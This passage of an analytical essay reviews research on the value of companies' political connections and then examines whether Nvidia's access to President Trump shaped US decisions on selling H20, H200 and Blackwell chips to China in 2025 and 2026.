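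The most frequent visitors in that version were the heads of Honeywell, with 30 meetings, and General Electric, with 22, according to the International Business Times. Trump closed the visitor logs to the public in April 2017. This made a thorough study of his own visitors impossible, according to Financial Advisor's *Visiting the White House Can Boost Your Stock Price*.

### Connections to one powerful person

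Other researchers have looked for events that suddenly made an existing connection more or less valuable, such as the choice of Timothy Geithner as Treasury Secretary in November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis. As head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Geithner knew the leaders of some financial companies well and others not at all. *The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) found that the connected companies had abnormal returns of about 6 per cent after the first full day of trading and about 12 per cent after ten days.

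The study measured connections in several ways, including the companies' location in New York, Geithner's meetings in 2007 and 2008, and the boards of charities and other non-profit organisations he sat on. Many bank shares were swinging wildly that month, so a gain of this size could have had other causes. But the connected companies' shares did unusually badly later, when news broke that problems with Geithner's taxes might prevent his confirmation. It is hard to think of a reason other than their connections to him why both pieces of news should have affected the same companies. The exact size of the gain is less certain, since a 2013 version of the study put it at around 15 per cent.

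The result could arise without corruption. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that investors may have expected Geithner to rely on a small network of financial executives for advice because he had to act fast. Kwak, a co-author, had made a similar argument about regulators.

Trump's first election offers a cleaner comparison in one respect. Companies that seek out politicians may differ from those that do not, but companies did not form ties with Trump when he was a property developer because they expected him to become president. *Surprise election for Trump connections* (Child, Massoud and colleagues, 2021) identified the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, that already had ties to him. Their shares had abnormal returns of up to 3.7 per cent after the 2016 election, according to *How Trump-connected companies profited from his presidency* (Brooks, 2021). That is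 the highest figure because the study measured returns over several periods, from six to twenty-one days.

After the inauguration, the connected companies performed better, received more government contracts and faced fewer unfavourable regulatory actions. Child and colleagues checked whether the companies' industry, campaign donations or lobbying could explain the difference and concluded that none of these could. *Presidential Power and Shareholder Wealth*, a related paper by Schabus, one of the co-authors, adds that companies fell in value when they later lost their connection to the administration.

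Nadia Massoud, another co-author, told Melbourne Business School that the team could not tell whether Trump had done the companies personal favours or whether they and the government understood each other better. "Thus, we make no suggestion of cronyism or lack thereof," she said.

Connections to politicians do not always make a company more valuable. In *Estimating the value of connections to Vice-President Cheney*, Fisman, Fisman and colleagues studied companies linked to Dick Cheney through their boards of directors. They measured how share prices responded when Cheney had heart attacks, which threatened to end his career. They also measured the response when George W. Bush chose him as his running mate, and when Bush's chances of winning in 2000 or the likelihood of war in Iraq changed. They estimated that the ties were worth zero, according to *The Value of Connections to Dick Cheney*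 (2008), a description of the working paper.

Raymond Fisman had earlier used the same approach in Indonesia, where rumours about President Suharto's health moved the shares of companies close to his family. Bankers in Jakarta thought the whole market would fall 20 per cent if Suharto died. From this, Fisman estimated that the best-connected companies owed about 23 per cent of their value to Suharto, according to the *Survey paper on corruption* (2012).

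Connections to Suharto may have mattered more than connections to Cheney because Indonesia was a dictatorship, while the United States has working courts and a free press. That would not explain why connections to Geithner mattered. Acemoglu and colleagues think connections can matter a great deal even in the United States in a crisis when officials have unusual freedom to decide. A vice president also has fewer favours to hand out than a Treasury Secretary who is rescuing banks. An official who can grant or refuse an export licence for a particular chip is more like Geithner than Cheney in this respect, although no banking crisis is forcing a quick decision.

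*Politics and Finance* (2025), a survey of the research, concludes that political ties generally create substantial value for shareholders. This probably describes the published work accurately, but it may overstate the typical effect if studies that find large gains are easier to publish than studies that find none.

### Who got out of the China tariffs

*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies the government's decisions directly, so its findings don't depend on investors' beliefs. In 2018 Trump began imposing tariffs on Chinese imports, and companies could ask the US Trade Representative, the President's trade negotiator, to exempt particular products. The office said it would consider whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether the product was strategically important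 to the Chinese government.

The office approved 1,022 of the 7,015 applications in the sample, or 14.6 per cent. Applications were more likely to succeed if they met the official criteria, or if the company had given more to Republicans in the 2016 elections, two years before the tariffs existed. A company whose donations to Republicans, relative to its size, were one standard deviation higher was 3.94 percentage points more likely to succeed. The same increase in donations to Democrats made success 3.40 points less likely. Higher spending on lobbying added 2.15 points, and companies that hired lobbyists who worked in the Trump administration before or afterwards were also more likely to succeed.

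The penalty for giving to Democrats is the strongest evidence of political bias among these results. Lobbying may help because it gives officials useful facts, and donors to the ruling party may find it easier to get a hearing. But a company that says it cannot buy a component outside China is just as likely to be telling the truth if it has donated to Democrats. Fotak and colleagues therefore conclude that officials were exchanging favours for support and punishing companies that had backed the other side.

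The researchers could not assign donations to companies at random, so some hidden difference between Republican and Democratic donors might explain the pattern. But the pattern held when they excluded the most obviously affected states and industries and when they allowed for the number of jobs at stake. The overall distortion was moderate. They estimate that without political connections the office would have approved about 928 applications instead of 1,022. The difference of 94 is a net figure, since some companies lost exemptions because of their politics.

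Investors seem to have understood how the system worked. An approval raised a company's shares by about 0.55 per cent on average over five days. The gain was about 2 per cent when the company's politics and its case had made approval unlikely. There was no significant gain when approval had been likely, presumably because investors already expected it.

The Commerce Department ran a separate exemption scheme for Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs of the same year, with oversight from an inspector general. Fotak and colleagues found no connection between donations and approvals in that scheme. The two schemes differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that an independent check on officials may reduce favouritism. Fotak and colleagues also cite some earlier studies that found lobbying had little or no effect on trade policy. According to a summary of their study published by the Cato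 Institute, the findings are specific to one administration.

### Who gets a meeting, and what clients pay for

None of these researchers could control who was politically connected. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, came closer by running an experiment with CREDO, a political organisation that was asking 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members about a bill. All the members due to attend had donated to political campaigns. CREDO told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were "local campaign donors" and told the others only that they were "local constituents" (The Washington Times, 2014).

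In an experiment described by the Election Law Blog, only 2.4 per cent of congressional offices made the member or the chief of staff available when they believed the visitors were ordinary constituents. Senior people made themselves available three to four times as often when the office was told the visitors were donors. The offices told this were chosen at random, so the information must have caused the difference.

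The experiment doesn't show why the offices favored donors. Kalla and Broockman told an interviewer that offices might want to please people who could give them money, but might also expect donors to be better informed or more likely to vote. They also didn't test whether a meeting changed how members of Congress voted. In their summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, they argue that large donors must find it much easier to get a hearing, since the visitors in the experiment were unknown to the offices. This is plausible, but it extrapolates from small donors and congressional staff, and a chief executive who sees the President can offer more than a donation.

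*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2011) used the disclosure reports that lobbyists file with the Senate and found that clients paid a larger and more consistent premium for connections than for expertise. When a politician moved to a committee with a different subject, the lobbyists connected to him tended to change subject too, which would be surprising if they mainly supplied expertise. Expertise still counted for something, and the published version of the study identifies a group of experts to whom even politicians of the opposite party listen.

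Companies have behaved the same way in Trump's second term. Sludge's *K Street's Trump Boom* (2026) found that in the term's first year, new clients paid $145 million to six lobbying firms led by people who had worked or raised money for Trump. One of these firms, Ballard Partners, increased its revenue by more than 350 per cent in 2025, to over $88 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026). The clients evidently think these connections are worth a lot of money. They could be wrong, and some companies may hire well-connected lobbyists only to protect themselves against rivals that have done so.

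### What experts said about AI policy in 2024

Early research on AI companies' influence relied on interviews. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February of that year with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone working at the time for a developer of general-purpose AI.

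Wei and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. A company that persuades the government to adopt a good policy has influence, but this isn't capture. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because the people they interviewed named 14 goals that AI regulation should serve. In *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, Bombardini and Trebbi say that measuring how far lobbying pulls policy away from the public's interests is one of the main unsolved problems in their field.

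Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured yet, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. Most feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none, whereas Stigler's followers might expect large companies to seek strict rules that keep out competitors.

Experts brought up agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. Experts treated donations and gifts as important at the time in only four. Status came up in seven, and one European interviewee thought that elected officials liked to be close to "the cool tech CEO". The agenda-setting included arguments that regulation would make America lose an AI race with China, and that AI developers were too important to the economy or to politics for the government to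 interfere with them. The second argument closely resembles the General Motors comparison, and the interviewees described it a year before Trump returned to office.

These counts show how many experts worried about a method, not how well it worked. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak thought financial regulators had identified with the banks, but the interviews took place before people from venture capital and AI companies took some of the main White House jobs in AI policy. Some later researchers treat capture as a fact. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorts the industry's methods into categories and draws lessons from tobacco, drugs and oil, but a catalogue of methods cannot show how often they succeed.

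### Trump's second term

According to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate America Retools Lobbying Strategies in Trump 2.0* (2026), Trump himself increasingly makes the executive branch's decisions, and fewer people have real influence over them. Access to him should therefore be worth more than access to earlier presidents. The relevant recent studies measure political alignment by donations and do not use records of meetings.

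*The Value of Corporate Political Alignment* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) compared the donations of 71 companies with prediction-market odds of a Trump victory in 2024, updated every few minutes. For each percentage point his odds rose, the shares of Republican-leaning companies gained 0.25 per cent relative to those of Democratic-leaning ones. On the first trading day after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024, the gap was 1.2 per cent. *How CEO donations drive stock prices* (Koch and Schiereck, 2025) looked at chief executives' own donations. Five days after the election, companies with Republican-leaning chief executives had abnormal returns 3.5 percentage points higher than companies with Democratic-leaning ones.

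Investors expected Trump's victory to be better for companies on his side. Koch and Schiereck emphasise personal loyalty, but these companies may also have expected to gain from his tax or energy policies, which apply to supporters and opponents alike. Both studies concern expectations around an election, so they cannot show what happened once Trump was in office.

The Financial Times' *How dozens of Trump's donors have benefited from his second term* identified at least 30 people and companies that had received some benefit from the White House and had together given more than $116 million to Trump's causes. *The New York Times* examined people and companies that had given at least $250,000 since the 2024 election. In an extract reposted by Clean Up City of St. Augustine (2025), it reported that more than half had benefited from the administration's actions or statements, or were in an industry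 that had. It added that nobody could prove that any donation had directly led to favourable treatment.

Neither count includes a comparison with companies that gave nothing. Many of those companies must also be in industries that gained from something the administration did or said, so "more than half" may not be unusual. The study of the 2018 tariffs is more convincing because it includes the 5,993 applications that failed.

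That study would be hard to repeat for the tariffs of Trump's second term. *Trump grants tariff breaks to 'politically connected' companies, Senate Democrats say* (Aspan, 2026) reports that two leading Senate Democrats have accused the administration of granting relief to large companies whose chief executives court the President. Apple is among the companies whose products have escaped the worst of the tariffs. The advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative alleges that officials now grant exemptions in private on the basis of personal connections, whereas in the first term there was at least a formal procedure. If that is true, there may be no list of the companies that were refused, and researchers would be unable to compare them with the successful ones.

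## Did Nvidia's access open chip sales to China?

Nvidia's attempts to sell chips to China let us compare decisions about one company instead of comparing different companies. From April 2025 to December 2026 the Trump administration repeatedly decided what Nvidia could sell there, and it sometimes refused. Huang saw Trump many times in this period. If access were enough to open the Chinese market, he should have got what he wanted each time.

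| Date | Decision | Result for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2025 | White House reportedly drops a plan to restrict the H20 | Favourable |
| Mid-April 2025 | Government requires a licence for the H20 | Unfavourable |
| May 2025 | White House declines to ease the controls on China | Unfavourable |
| July 2025 | Government promises H20 licences | Favourable |
| August 2025 | Trump sets a 15 per cent revenue share for the H20 | Favourable, at a price |
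| Autumn 2025 | Trump rules out Blackwell sales | Unfavourable |
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales for a 25 per cent share | Favourable, at a price |
| January 2026 | New rule opens H200 applications to individual review | Favourable, with conditions |
| By May 2026 | Commerce Department approves about a quarter of the chips requested | Partly favourable |
| November and December 2026 | Trump still refuses Blackwell, but expects to allow it later | Unfavourable for now |

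### The H20 in 2025

At the start of 2025 the H20 was the best AI chip that Nvidia could still sell in China. In February, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a surprisingly capable chatbot, Elizabeth Warren and the Republican senator Josh Hawley called for controls on the H20. By early April officials had a new control ready and could have imposed it within days. On 9 April NPR reported that the White House had backed off, in a story carried by OPB (2025). One of NPR's two anonymous sources said the change came after Nvidia promised to invest in American data centres. The headline on another station's copy, WBHM's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, instead mentions a dinner that Huang had attended at Trump's Florida club, where a seat cost $1 million.

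Neither the dinner nor the promised investment protected the H20. On 15 April, Nvidia disclosed a new licence requirement for the chip and said it expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders. According to its filing, the government first notified the company on 9 April, the day of NPR's story about the reprieve. NPR's sources may have been wrong, or the White House may have changed its mind twice in a few days.

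In May, Huang again failed to get the controls on China relaxed. At a trade fair in Taipei, he called them a "failure" and urged Washington to loosen them before American companies lost the Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser and former venture capitalist, responded within hours. He expressed "huge respect for Jensen" but said both political parties were still worried about what could happen to the chips once they were inside China, according to TTNews' *Trump Team Resists Nvidia, Upholds AI Export Curbs to China*. Krishnan agreed with Huang about most other countries and pointed to the deals American companies had just announced in the Gulf. Huang had been in Riyadh with Trump eight days earlier. In the same month, the same officials gave Nvidia the policy it wanted for Saudi Arabia but not for China.

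The government reversed itself on the H20 in July. Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant it licences, and its smaller rival AMD received the same promise for a similar chip. *The New York Times* reported that Huang had put his case to Trump in the Oval Office. But Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Reuters that the H20's return was part of an agreement with China over rare-earth magnets. American carmakers and arms makers need these magnets, and Beijing had restricted their export in April.

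In August, Trump demanded payment for allowing the sales. At a White House news conference, he said he had told Nvidia to "pay us as a country something because I'm giving you a release". He had first proposed 20 per cent of the company's H20 revenue in China, and he credited Huang with talking him down to 15 per cent, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). AMD accepted the same terms. When Nvidia published its results at the end of August, the government had not yet issued a regulation for collecting the money.

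### Blackwell refused, the H200 allowed

At the same news conference, Trump said he might also allow sales of a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 per cent less computing power. The idea came up again before he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Huang had pressed Trump to allow the sales, but Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials told the President that the sales would endanger national security. After the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed Blackwell. A few days later, he said on television that only the United States would have the most advanced chips.

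This is Nvidia's most informative defeat because Huang had good access, Trump had sounded willing, and a summit with Xi offered an obvious occasion. Trump's advisers objected, and he followed their advice.

Nvidia then got permission to sell China the H200, a chip one generation older. Huang met Trump on 3 December 2025, while officials were still considering the H200. When reporters asked Trump whether he had told Huang which chips he could sell to China, Trump said, "He knows," and added, "Smart man" (Business Chief's *Inside Jensen Huang’s Meeting with Trump Amid AI Chip Debate*). Lutnick told CNBC that Trump and Huang had talked about the H200 "more than a dozen times", Asianet Newsable reported. Lutnick said Huang mainly argued, as he also did in public, for keeping Chinese developers on American technology.

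On 8 December Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. He wrote that he had told Xi, who had "responded positively", and that the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. The permission excluded Blackwell and its successor, Rubin (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*).

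In an interview with two House committees a year later, Huang said Trump had asked for 50 per cent of the proceeds, he himself had offered 15, and they had settled on 25. He called the chance to take part in the Chinese market "a big gift" for Nvidia. Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, took these figures from the transcript the committees released on 4 December 2026.

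The government collects the 25 per cent as an import tariff, although the term "revenue share" suggests a cut of each sale. Nvidia has to bring the chips from Taiwan into the United States, where it pays the tariff, before sending them on to China. Taxing the chips as imports matters legally because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

### Teter and the Commerce Department

Trump's announcement did not license any sales. The Commerce Department first had to change its rules, under which officials refused licence applications unless the seller gave them a strong reason to approve. In January 2026 it published a rule that lets officials consider H200 applications case by case if the applicant meets extra security requirements. The department still had to settle the conditions for each licence, which meant a lot of work for Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel.

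Teter described this work to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 2 December 2026. He said that around the beginning of the year he received draft security conditions for the H200 from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security. To help Kessler, Teter showed the draft to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which are large Chinese technology companies and potential buyers. He combined their edits into a single position. At Kessler's request, he then joined a call among several US government agencies and told them what the Chinese companies wanted.

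This account comes from *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), written by the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The majority claims in a heading that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions, which overstates the testimony it describes. The companies proposed changes, but the majority does not identify any that the government accepted. Officials often ask companies whether a draft rule would work in practice, but a seller much less often collects its buyers' objections and presents them on a call among the agencies that are supposed to protect the country from those buyers.

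In February, Freifeld (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions* that Washington had been ready for about two weeks to let ByteDance buy the H200, but that Nvidia had not agreed to the conditions. One was a "know your customer" requirement, under which Nvidia would have to check who was buying and using the chips. The government wanted it in order to keep the chips from the Chinese military. The report relied on one anonymous source, but it fits Teter's account of a negotiation over the conditions. Nvidia was able to delay its own licence because the government also wanted the sales to go ahead.

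Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays the claim that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. This would be a sign of Nvidia's influence only if Kessler was acting for the company. He may just have been carrying out a decision the President had already announced.

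Officials also refused some of Teter's requests. In 2025 he asked export enforcement officials about their investigation of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling. Kessler, the bureau's head, had referred him to them, but they reportedly replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open case. The episode shows that Teter could easily reach the bureau's head, but that this access did not determine what the staff would do.

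Sources told CBS News that Lutnick was among Teter's frequent contacts, but Teter testified that Kessler was his contact on the most important documents. *Every time Trump was mentioned in Nvidia lawyer's testimony* (Gooding, 2026) lists only eight mentions in hours of questioning, although Teter did discuss the White House's expectation that it would receive a share of the China sales. Nvidia evidently divided the work between Huang, who argued with the President about whether to sell and at what price, and Teter, who worked on the conditions with the officials who wrote them.

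### Licences and deliveries

In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing for another summit with Xi, and Huang was there too. That month Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200. The full scale of the approvals became public only in November, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released normally confidential licensing records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) shows that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that the bureau had approved more than 879,000. The figures include AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's.

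The bureau had not approved about 74 per cent of the chips requested, though some applications may still have been under review. By 11 May 2026 it had approved 21 applications, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisi, Çin'e yapay zeka çipi ihracatına yönelik lisans bilgilerini yayımladı* (2026). Approval rates varied by buyer. The bureau approved 75,000 of the 948,950 chips requested for Alibaba, or about 8 per cent, but all 150,000 requested for Tencent, all 43,000 for Baidu and all 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, so the bureau did not treat being listed as a reason to refuse.

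The four companies' 272,000 chips are 31 per cent of the 879,000 approved for China. Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 decision in 2025, called it "astonishing" that more than 30 per cent of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies, but that share is of approvals, not shipments. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the Reuters story that quotes McGuire, also warns that nobody could tell how many approvals had led to shipments.

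Few of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China by July 2026. Huang said on the day of his December 2025 meeting with Trump that he did not know whether China would accept them (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips*, 2025). A Commerce Department official told Congress in late February that Nvidia had not yet sold any to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Reuters found in May that Nvidia had still delivered none. In July, Kessler testified that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

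Sales rose in the following months and then stopped. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. In November Colette Kress, who was running the company after Huang's resignation, said it was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume. She did not explain why, but Beijing had restricted H200 imports to make China less dependent on American technology. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports, and that several Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. These figures are in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

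Neither government has published a count of deliveries, but the sales figure allows a rough estimate. If an H200 costs about $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000. The true number could be lower if the total includes whole servers, or higher if large customers got a discount. An estimate in the tens of thousands also fits several companies having 10,000 each. China would then have received roughly a tenth of the chips Washington approved. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion at the same price, more than seven times the quarter's licensed sales, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them as sold in that quarter.

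The same thing had happened with the H20. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it soon after Trump allowed its sale, and Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Both times, Nvidia won permission from Washington to sell the chip, and then Beijing limited purchases. Huang's access to Trump could not help with that, except perhaps by getting Trump to raise the matter with Xi.

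Nvidia could have had influence in Washington despite weak sales, since a company can change a decision without making money from it. But the weak sales made any such influence less valuable, and using the 879,000 approvals to measure Nvidia's success or the danger to American security would exaggerate both.

### Trump's remarks on Blackwell

In November 2026 Trump returned to the question of Blackwell exports. He told Fox News in Shenzhen that he would let Nvidia sell the chips to China "in two or three years", because the company would have something better by then (ChinaTechNews.com, *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years*, 2026). His term ends in January 2029, so the decision might not be his. On 29 November he told reporters that China should not have access to Blackwell (the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Трамп*, 2026). Two days later he said that Nvidia's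 new chips would make Blackwell obsolete "fairly soon" and suggested that he would not mind selling it then (Stanciuc, *Trump plays down Blackwell export curbs as he backs Jensen Huang*, 2026).

These remarks are less contradictory than they sound. Trump refuses to let Nvidia sell China the current generation of chips but is willing to let it sell the previous one. He followed the same rule in December 2025, when he allowed exports of the H200 but not Blackwell. Under such a rule, Blackwell becomes available for export once Nvidia brings out its next generation, which it will do anyway, so Nvidia doesn't need to persuade Trump to allow Blackwell sales now.

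Trump may have wanted stricter controls than he got. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 11 November that he had approved new limits on Nvidia's sales to China three times, and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had stalled them each time, once after a confrontation in the Oval Office. They relied on unnamed sources, and people on the losing side of a dispute inside an administration have a reason to talk to journalists. If the report is right, Nvidia benefited more from Lutnick's inaction than from any decision by Trump. Even so, Lutnick may have been trying to protect the trade talks with China rather than help Nvidia.

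### What explains the decisions?

Six of the ten decisions in the table went at least partly Nvidia's way, but that count overstates the company's success. The first reprieve lasted a few days at most, and the promise of H20 licences in July and the price in August were two stages of one decision. If the reprieve is left out and those two stages are counted once, Nvidia won four times and lost four times. Huang had access before both the wins and the losses, so access alone cannot explain the difference between them.

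Chip policy changed along with relations with Beijing, which varied a great deal. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025, as Trump was raising tariffs on China to extraordinary levels, and allowed its sale again in July during a truce. It allowed the H200 less than six weeks after the summit in South Korea. A former official who had worked for both Trump and Biden told The Wire China (2025) that the administration would not do much on export controls until it had settled most of what Trump wanted on trade. Together with Lutnick's remark about magnets, this makes bargaining over rare earths the best explanation of the July decision. AMD's equal treatment also supports this explanation, because a personal favour to Huang would not have needed to include his competitor.

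Bargaining explains the approval of H200 sales less well. Xi's government then blocked most of the chips, which is odd if Trump was offering Xi a concession. Beijing may have wanted the controls relaxed on principle, or Trump may have misjudged what Beijing would value. But Blackwell chips would have been a bigger concession, and Trump withheld them at the summit.

The views of Trump's advisers fit the record better. He refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips when Rubio and others opposed them, and he allowed H200 sales when Sacks, his AI adviser, supported selling American chips abroad. On this account, Huang only had to reinforce what Trump was already hearing. But the advisers' views weren't fixed. Krishnan defended the China controls in May 2025, and two months later the government agreed to allow H20 sales. The government may have overruled him because of the trade talks, or Nvidia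 may have helped to change the advisers' minds. If so, Nvidia influenced the decision through them, and their agreement isn't really an alternative to Nvidia's influence as an explanation.

Some officials told The Wire China that the deals with Nvidia and AMD resulted from a vacuum inside the administration, not a deliberate change of strategy. If they are right, Huang's access would matter more, because a president with no settled policy is easier to persuade than one whose officials have agreed on a plan.

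Another explanation is competition from Huawei. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cites one person familiar with the deliberations, who said Trump allowed the H200 after concluding that the sales carried less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance. Officials had considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to flooding China with them to overwhelm Huawei. Huawei could offer comparable systems even if, as McGuire said, the H200 was six times better than China's best available chip, because a system can make up for weaker chips by using more of them.

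Trump's decision looks like a security judgement made on its merits, but its reasoning also matches a warning Huang had been giving in public since at least May, that the controls would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Trump could have heard this argument from Huang, Sacks or intelligence officials, and outsiders cannot tell which of them persuaded him. The source matters because Nvidia would have warned about Huawei whether or not Huawei's systems were any good. An intelligence assessment would have been better evidence, if Trump had one.

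Trump certainly wanted money for the Treasury, since he asked for half the proceeds of the H200. Huang had put the Chinese market at $50 billion for 2026, and a quarter of that would be $12.5 billion. A quarter of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia reported for August to October is $600 million, or about 0.01 per cent of what the federal government takes in each year. But the timing is wrong for revenue to be the main cause of the H20 decision, because officials had promised the licences in July and Trump announced the payment in August. Revenue also doesn't explain why he refused Blackwell, which would have brought in more. Money seems to have made Trump more comfortable with sales he was already inclined to allow.

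Nvidia did more than inform the government and leave the decision to it, which is all Huang has said the company can do. He had no power to issue a licence, but he bargained, answering a demand for 50 per cent with an offer of 15. Teter's work on the licence conditions also went well beyond supplying facts.

Nvidia's influence is easiest to demonstrate in the price. Trump said that Huang had talked him down on the H20, and Huang gave Congress a similar account of the H200. On sales of $2.4 billion, the difference between 50 and 25 per cent is $600 million, over a hundred times what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025. Not all of this was Huang's achievement, since Trump likes to open negotiations with a high figure and might have accepted 25 per cent from anyone. Still, only someone who could talk to the President in person could have negotiated the price.

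Whether Trump would have allowed the H200 without Nvidia's efforts is harder to judge, because nobody has produced a document or witness that settles it. Huang and Trump discussed the chip more than a dozen times, officials later gave largely the same reasons as Huang, and Beijing showed little interest in buying it in quantity. Nvidia's efforts therefore more likely than not changed this decision. The case is stronger than for the H20, which the trade talks with China might have released anyway. The main reason for doubt is that Sacks could have made the same argument to Trump at any time, with or without a visit from Huang.

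## Is what is good for Nvidia good for the United States?

Nvidia's efforts probably helped open the Chinese market to the H200, but that doesn't make the decision to allow the sales a bad one. Whether it serves the United States depends on how the sales affect each country and what would happen without them.

### Huang's case for selling to China

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States does best when the world builds AI on American technology. He had explained his reasoning more fully in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025). Programmers prefer a computing platform that many people own. The software they write for it makes it more useful, so more people buy it. Nvidia's platform is its chips and CUDA, the software that lets programmers use them. Chinese developers who work on this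 platform improve it for everyone else. If they can't buy Nvidia's chips, he argued, they will improve Huawei's instead, and China will sell the result around the world.

Huang sees a precedent in Huawei's 5G mobile networks. In *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), a transcript from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, he said that Huawei had a billion phone users to itself in China. This let it grow large enough to export its networks to the countries in Beijing's Belt and Road investment programme.

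Huang also makes a financial argument. He told Stratechery that the H20 ban had cost Nvidia $15 billion in sales and the American government probably $3 billion in taxes. He told the CSIS audience that worldwide sales pay for research that keeps American technology ahead, and that a richer country can afford a stronger military.

Some people outside Nvidia agree with Huang. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, told him that Washington had its policy backwards, because it restricted chips but let China buy chip-making equipment, which is easier to track. *Nvidia as a Pillar of the American Tech Stack* (Tews, 2026), published by the conservative American Enterprise Institute, repeats Huang's comparison with solar energy and rare earths, where losing markets left America vulnerable. The technology strategist Paul Triolo said in a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand that the controls were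 "not working and will not lead to US dominance in AI".

### Does Nvidia need Chinese customers?

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, or 2 per cent of the total. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming none from AI chips for Chinese data centres, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

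Nvidia also returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the October quarter, nearly twelve times its licensed China sales. It has enough spare cash to pay for its research without Chinese customers.

Huang estimates that the whole Chinese market is worth $50 billion a year, which is more than Nvidia's recent sales there and about 11 per cent of its revenue at the current rate. But Nvidia would gain that much only if it could make extra chips for China. Rush Doshi told the Council on Foreign Relations briefing that the company could already earn the same money from American buyers, because the same Taiwanese factories make the chips for both countries. On his account, selling to China mostly changes who gets the chips.

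### Would Chinese developers stay with Nvidia?

Chinese developers used to depend on American chips. Of 103 Chinese AI models released in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware, according to *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (Hiscott, 2025). Hiscott, who opposes selling American chips to China, says Chinese chips are less reliable and their software less mature, which makes training a model on them slower and more expensive.

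That dependence has weakened. The research firm IDC found that Nvidia had 34 per cent of the Chinese market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026, while Huawei had 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 per cent in a year, to 678,000 chips.

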